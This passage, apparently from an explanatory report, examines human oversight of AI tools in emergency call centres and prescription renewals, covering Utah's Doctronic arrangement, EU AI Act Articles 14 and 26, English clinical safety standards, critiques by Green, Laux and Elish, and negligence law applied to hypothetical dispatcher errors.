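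The trigger also shouldn't depend entirely on the company's own reviewers. Doctronic must tell pharmacists which prescriptions its AI renewed, and they can send any of these to a physician. Pharmacists don't work for Doctronic, and some know the patient. A sudden increase in the renewals they query could reveal a problem that the monthly sample missed, provided someone counts the queries for each medicine, not just the total.

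Bringing back full review also requires physicians with time to do it. ABC News reports that Oskowitz envisions AI allowing doctors to manage thousands more patients. If Doctronic grew to 20,000 renewals a month and each review took three minutes, full review would require 1,000 hours of physicians' time a month. If the company had cut its staff to match its 5% sample, it would have only 50 hours available, and would have to rush reviews or let a long queue build.

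The state could require companies to keep enough physicians on call, or to stop accepting requests when they can't review them. If a company stopped accepting renewals, many patients could still get another 30 days' supply while a physician worked through the queue. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of a medicine that a patient is taking, without the prescriber's authorisation, as long as it isn't a controlled substance.

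## Who must provide expert review, and who answers when it fails?

In Utah, agreements with two companies determine when physicians must review an AI's prescriptions. The European Union and the English health service have written more general rules. The EU's rule describes what reviewers must be able to do, whatever their profession, while the English one requires a senior clinician.

### What the EU requires of overseers

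Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes several used in emergency services. It requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the software or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

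- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

A Copenhagen dispatcher could easily disregard an alert but would have had trouble interpreting one, because the software gave no reasons. In a call centre that uses an AI call-taker, a "safe state" would also require that callers still reach a person after somebody presses the stop button.

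The requirement on automation bias is weak, because people can be aware of the bias and still accept wrong answers. Physicians in the Pakistani trial had AI training, but planted errors still misled them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests can't easily address such requirements. An inspector can press a stop button to see whether it works, but would need an experiment to find out whether dispatchers resist a wrong prompt.

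The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out deployers' own duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk, and report serious incidents. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. In a city like Seattle, those logs could show which callers the software had suggested for the nurse line, but not what happened to them afterwards.

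A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that searches a crowd for faces in a database. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate verification matters because a second reviewer who sees the first one's answer may just agree with it. But the rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception may remove the second check where people most need it, since a wrong match in those settings could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

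### Which emergency systems do the rules cover?

The Act's list of high-risk uses appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It includes AI that classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or medical aid, decides which calls they answer first, or triages emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the categories. Its European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples:

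| What the AI does | Classification |
|---|---|
| Listens to a call and alerts the call-taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency | High-risk |
| Identifies life-threatening calls in a queue, while a person decides which to answer first | High-risk |
| Predicts a wildfire's path and recommends where to send crews | High-risk |
| Transcribes a call and picks out keywords | Outside the category |
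| Simulates emergencies for training | Outside the category |
| Interprets weather data for a plan that analysts and a commander must confirm | Exempt, as a preparatory task |

The first example closely resembles the Copenhagen software. It is high-risk even though the call-taker makes the decision, so a European city couldn't avoid the rules by pointing out that its dispatchers make the final call. Seattle's nurse-line prompts would probably also count as high-risk if the city were in the EU.

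Leaving out transcription is harder to defend, because a dispatcher who relies on a faulty transcript may make the same mistake as one who accepts a bad prompt. Article 14 would require no oversight of a tool that only transcribes. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI covered by existing EU product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by 2 December 2027 are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A public call centre that buys software in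 2027 could therefore use it without meeting the requirements for more than two and a half years after they begin for new systems.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply aren't ready. Their absence matters a great deal for oversight because Article 14 lists abilities without specifying how proficient anyone must be in them.

### England requires a clinician

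The English health service has two safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Both require a clinical safety officer. The officer must be a senior clinician with current professional registration and training in clinical risk management, according to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*.

The officer is responsible for a hazard log, which lists the ways the software could harm patients and what the organisation is doing about each. They also review or develop the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe to release. Suppose a manufacturer sells an AI that drafts clinical notes and sometimes leaves out allergies. The manufacturer's officer might record that a clinician will check every note. The hospital's officer could then object that the hospital's clinicians have two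 minutes between patients and won't have time.

A clinical safety officer's main job is closer to what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. The officer, a named clinician, is responsible for asking whether the people who check outputs can manage it, and doesn't have to check every output personally. But a clinician may not know how AI fails. The current versions of both standards date from 2018, and NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that they don't adequately address newer technologies, including AI. Focus groups of manufacturers, care providers and safety officers also found the arrangements for enforcing the standards insufficient.

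Health organisations are legally required only to "have regard to" the current standards, which gives them more room to depart from the standards than a duty to comply would. Later changes to the law created a duty to comply and extended it to IT suppliers, and NHS England expects future revisions of the standards to use it. A consultation on the revisions closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS's *Clinical Risk Management*.

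### Standards for American call centres

The professional standard for call review that APCO approved in October 2025 gives American emergency call centres expanded guidance on AI and automation, but it is not a law. It also includes scoring templates for police, fire and medical calls, and stronger procedures for ensuring that reviewers apply them consistently. Ohio's 2% review is compulsory, but it covers medical instructions to callers and isn't specifically about AI.

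In October 2025, APCO announced a separate standard on best practices for bringing AI into call centres and asked for volunteers to help write it, according to APCO International's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications*. The association is well placed to write it because its members know the work. But it has a partnership with GovWorx, which makes the software Long Beach is using to score dispatchers, so people without ties to vendors should have a say.

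A voluntary standard can still matter after an accident. If a call centre ignored its profession's advice on reviewing AI, an injured caller's lawyer could use that as evidence of carelessness.

### Do these rules expect too much of people?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight assume people can do things that the evidence suggests they can't, such as reliably spotting an algorithm's mistakes. He argued that these rules also make flawed systems seem acceptable by promising a human safeguard, so a government can adopt a tool it should have rejected.

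The experiments on wrong AI advice support the first part of this argument. For example, physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages missed at least two-thirds of the planted errors. The second part has some support too. Johann Laux, who studies the law of AI oversight, said on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, and that this trust is misplaced if the person can't oversee the system effectively. Seattle's fire department reassured the council that dispatchers make every decision, although the city had never carried out a public review of the AI.

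Madeleine Elish objects that the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame and so protects the technology. She calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Laux gives the example of two Boeing crashes for which people first blamed the pilots, before it emerged that an automated system had kept pushing the aircraft's nose down.

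In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin applies the idea to a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had failed to classify her correctly. Uber settled with her family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The example is less clear-cut than the Boeing one, because the driver was streaming a television show and could have watched the road. But Uber had also asked her to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours and react as soon as it failed, which people do badly.

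### Could a service prove that its oversight works?

One reply to Green is that a service can specify what its overseers must achieve and then test them. Gaube and colleagues provide a template for documenting who oversees what. A call centre could add a requirement, for example that dispatchers reject at least 80% of the wrong nurse-line prompts planted in recorded calls.

Laux describes the alternative as a checklist. An employer gives the overseer two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are bad, then records that the overseer has been well instructed. Someone has to test the overseer afterwards to know whether the instructions work. Laux would like researchers to evaluate every such policy before anyone relies on it, but he accepts that this is slow and expensive.

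Green proposes a similar remedy. He wants government agencies to show evidence that their proposed oversight works, and to get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. A legislature could require both. It would also need to specify a passing score, which Utah's agreement with Doctronic doesn't do.

Testing answers Green's first point well. If dispatchers catch only 30% of wrong prompts, the service can redesign the job or leave the software switched off. Testing only partly answers his second point, because even a high score wouldn't show whether a city should send frail callers to a nurse line at all. His proposal therefore includes public approval as well as evidence.

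Testing doesn't stop people from blaming the dispatcher either, but managers learn about the risk beforehand. If dispatchers catch 80% of wrong prompts in the test and the service then goes live, its managers have accepted that dispatchers will miss about one in five. They can't reasonably treat a miss as a surprising personal failure.

### Two calls that go wrong

Two calls to a hypothetical dispatcher, on different shifts, illustrate both sides of the argument. In the first, a 68-year-old man complains of indigestion and mentions that he is sweating. The software suggests referring him to the nurse line, and the dispatcher accepts. The man is having a heart attack and dies before an ambulance arrives.

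In the second call, the software displays an alert for cardiac arrest, but the caller says his wife is snoring. The dispatcher decides that she has fainted and dismisses the alert. The snoring was agonal breathing, and the woman dies.

| | Accepting the wrong prompt | Rejecting the correct alert |
|---|---|---|
| What the dispatcher could have done | Asked about chest pain before transferring him | Asked the caller to describe the breathing again |
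| What the employer could have done | Barred nurse-line prompts for callers who mention sweating, and rung transferred callers back | Required a breathing question after every alert, and trained staff with recordings of agonal breathing |
| What the vendor could have done | Tested the software on callers who play down their symptoms | Reduced false alarms, and told staff how often disputed alerts are right |

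How much the dispatcher could have prevented in the first call depends on what she asked. If the protocol required a question about chest pain and she skipped it because the prompt looked convincing, she had a real chance to save him. If she asked and he said he had no pain, she had much less reason to refuse the transfer.

Her employer had more options because it could act before and after the call. For example, it could set up call-backs, which a dispatcher can't do from her desk. Suppose the service transfers 9,000 callers a year and rings each of them back half an hour later. At three minutes a call, that takes 450 hours, or about a fifth of one full-time job. A call-back might not have saved a man who was dying quickly, but it would help callers whose condition worsens over several hours.

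The vendor may know things that neither of them knows. If another city had already reported that the software misjudged sweating callers, the vendor could have warned its other customers. Htin proposes that deployers report major failures and near misses to a central database, which would make such warnings depend less on the vendor.

The second call is a harder test of fairness. If disputed alerts are right only about 3% of the time, as in Copenhagen, then dismissing one, as Green did, is nearly always correct. She could fairly object that her employer expected her to pick out the few correct alerts by ear while questioning a frightened man. By Elish's argument, an inquiry might still focus on the record of a correct alert and Green's decision to dismiss it. Its file would probably not include the dozens of false alerts she had rightly dismissed.

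Htin describes the same dilemma for social workers who use predictive software. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

### How might negligence law treat them?

In a negligence claim, the injured person or their family usually has to show that someone who owed them a duty of care failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the harm. To decide what was reasonable, American courts often use a test named after the judge Learned Hand. As Htin explains, a party is negligent if it failed to take a precaution and

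B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss.

The second call shows how the test can treat two precautions differently. Suppose that asking about the breathing again takes ten seconds and always reveals an arrest, and that recognising an arrest raises the patient's chance of survival by ten percentage points. If 3% of disputed alerts are right, dispatchers would ask the question about 333 times for each life saved. That would take less than an hour in total, a tiny burden for saving a life. Sending a full response to every disputed alert would mean about 320 unnecessary responses for each life saved, and a court might well consider that too much to expect.

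It could therefore be reasonable for the dispatcher not to send the vehicles, but unreasonable for nobody to ask the question. If the protocol required her to ask it and she didn't, the failure was hers. If the protocol let her choose only between ignoring the alert and sending everything, the failure was mainly her employer's. The same test would count against an employer that had never considered call-backs.

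The family could still lose on causation. If recognition would have raised the woman's chance of survival from 10% to 20%, she would probably have died anyway. Many courts would reject the claim for that reason, though some allow damages for a lost chance. The man with the heart attack might have had a much better chance with a prompt ambulance, so his family's claim could be stronger even if the dispatcher's mistake was smaller.

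The dispatcher is unlikely to pay most of the damages herself. Employers are usually legally responsible for their staff's negligence. Pamela Hogan's estate, for example, sued the city and its contractor. Some places also give public emergency services partial immunity from such claims. Elish's worry therefore applies more to discipline, reputation and, as in the Uber case, criminal charges than to compensation.

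A claim against the vendor could be the hardest to prove, because the family can't easily find out why the software suggested the nurse line. Htin argues that courts should presume the developer was negligent after an unexplained harm unless the developer can show it followed a recognised standard for managing AI risks. This isn't the general rule, but some laws include parts of this approach. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, courts can presume that a product caused the harm if its technical complexity makes this excessively difficult for the victim to prove. Texas protects developers who follow a recognised risk framework.

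That kind of protection rewards vendors for managing risk, but it could also bring back the checklist problem. A vendor might complete every document in the framework without testing whether dispatchers notice its software's mistakes. A court could ask for test results as well as the documents.

Htin also wants employers to be liable if they put someone in charge of an AI without designing the job around what people can do. On this view, a hospital would be negligent if it never trained staff with simulations in which the AI fails. For the dispatcher, training would include both wrong prompts and correct alerts that sound wrong. Practising only with wrong prompts might have made her even more likely to dismiss the cardiac arrest alert.

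Fear of blame can make oversight worse. After an inquiry criticises a dispatcher for dismissing a correct alert, her colleagues may start to accept whatever the software suggests, because agreeing feels easier to defend. That would be especially dangerous with nurse-line prompts. An employer could reduce the pressure by promising not to discipline dispatchers who ask the required questions and make a reasonable decision, whether or not they agree with the AI. It could also judge them on a random sample of their decisions, so that one death doesn't outweigh hundreds of calls they handled well.
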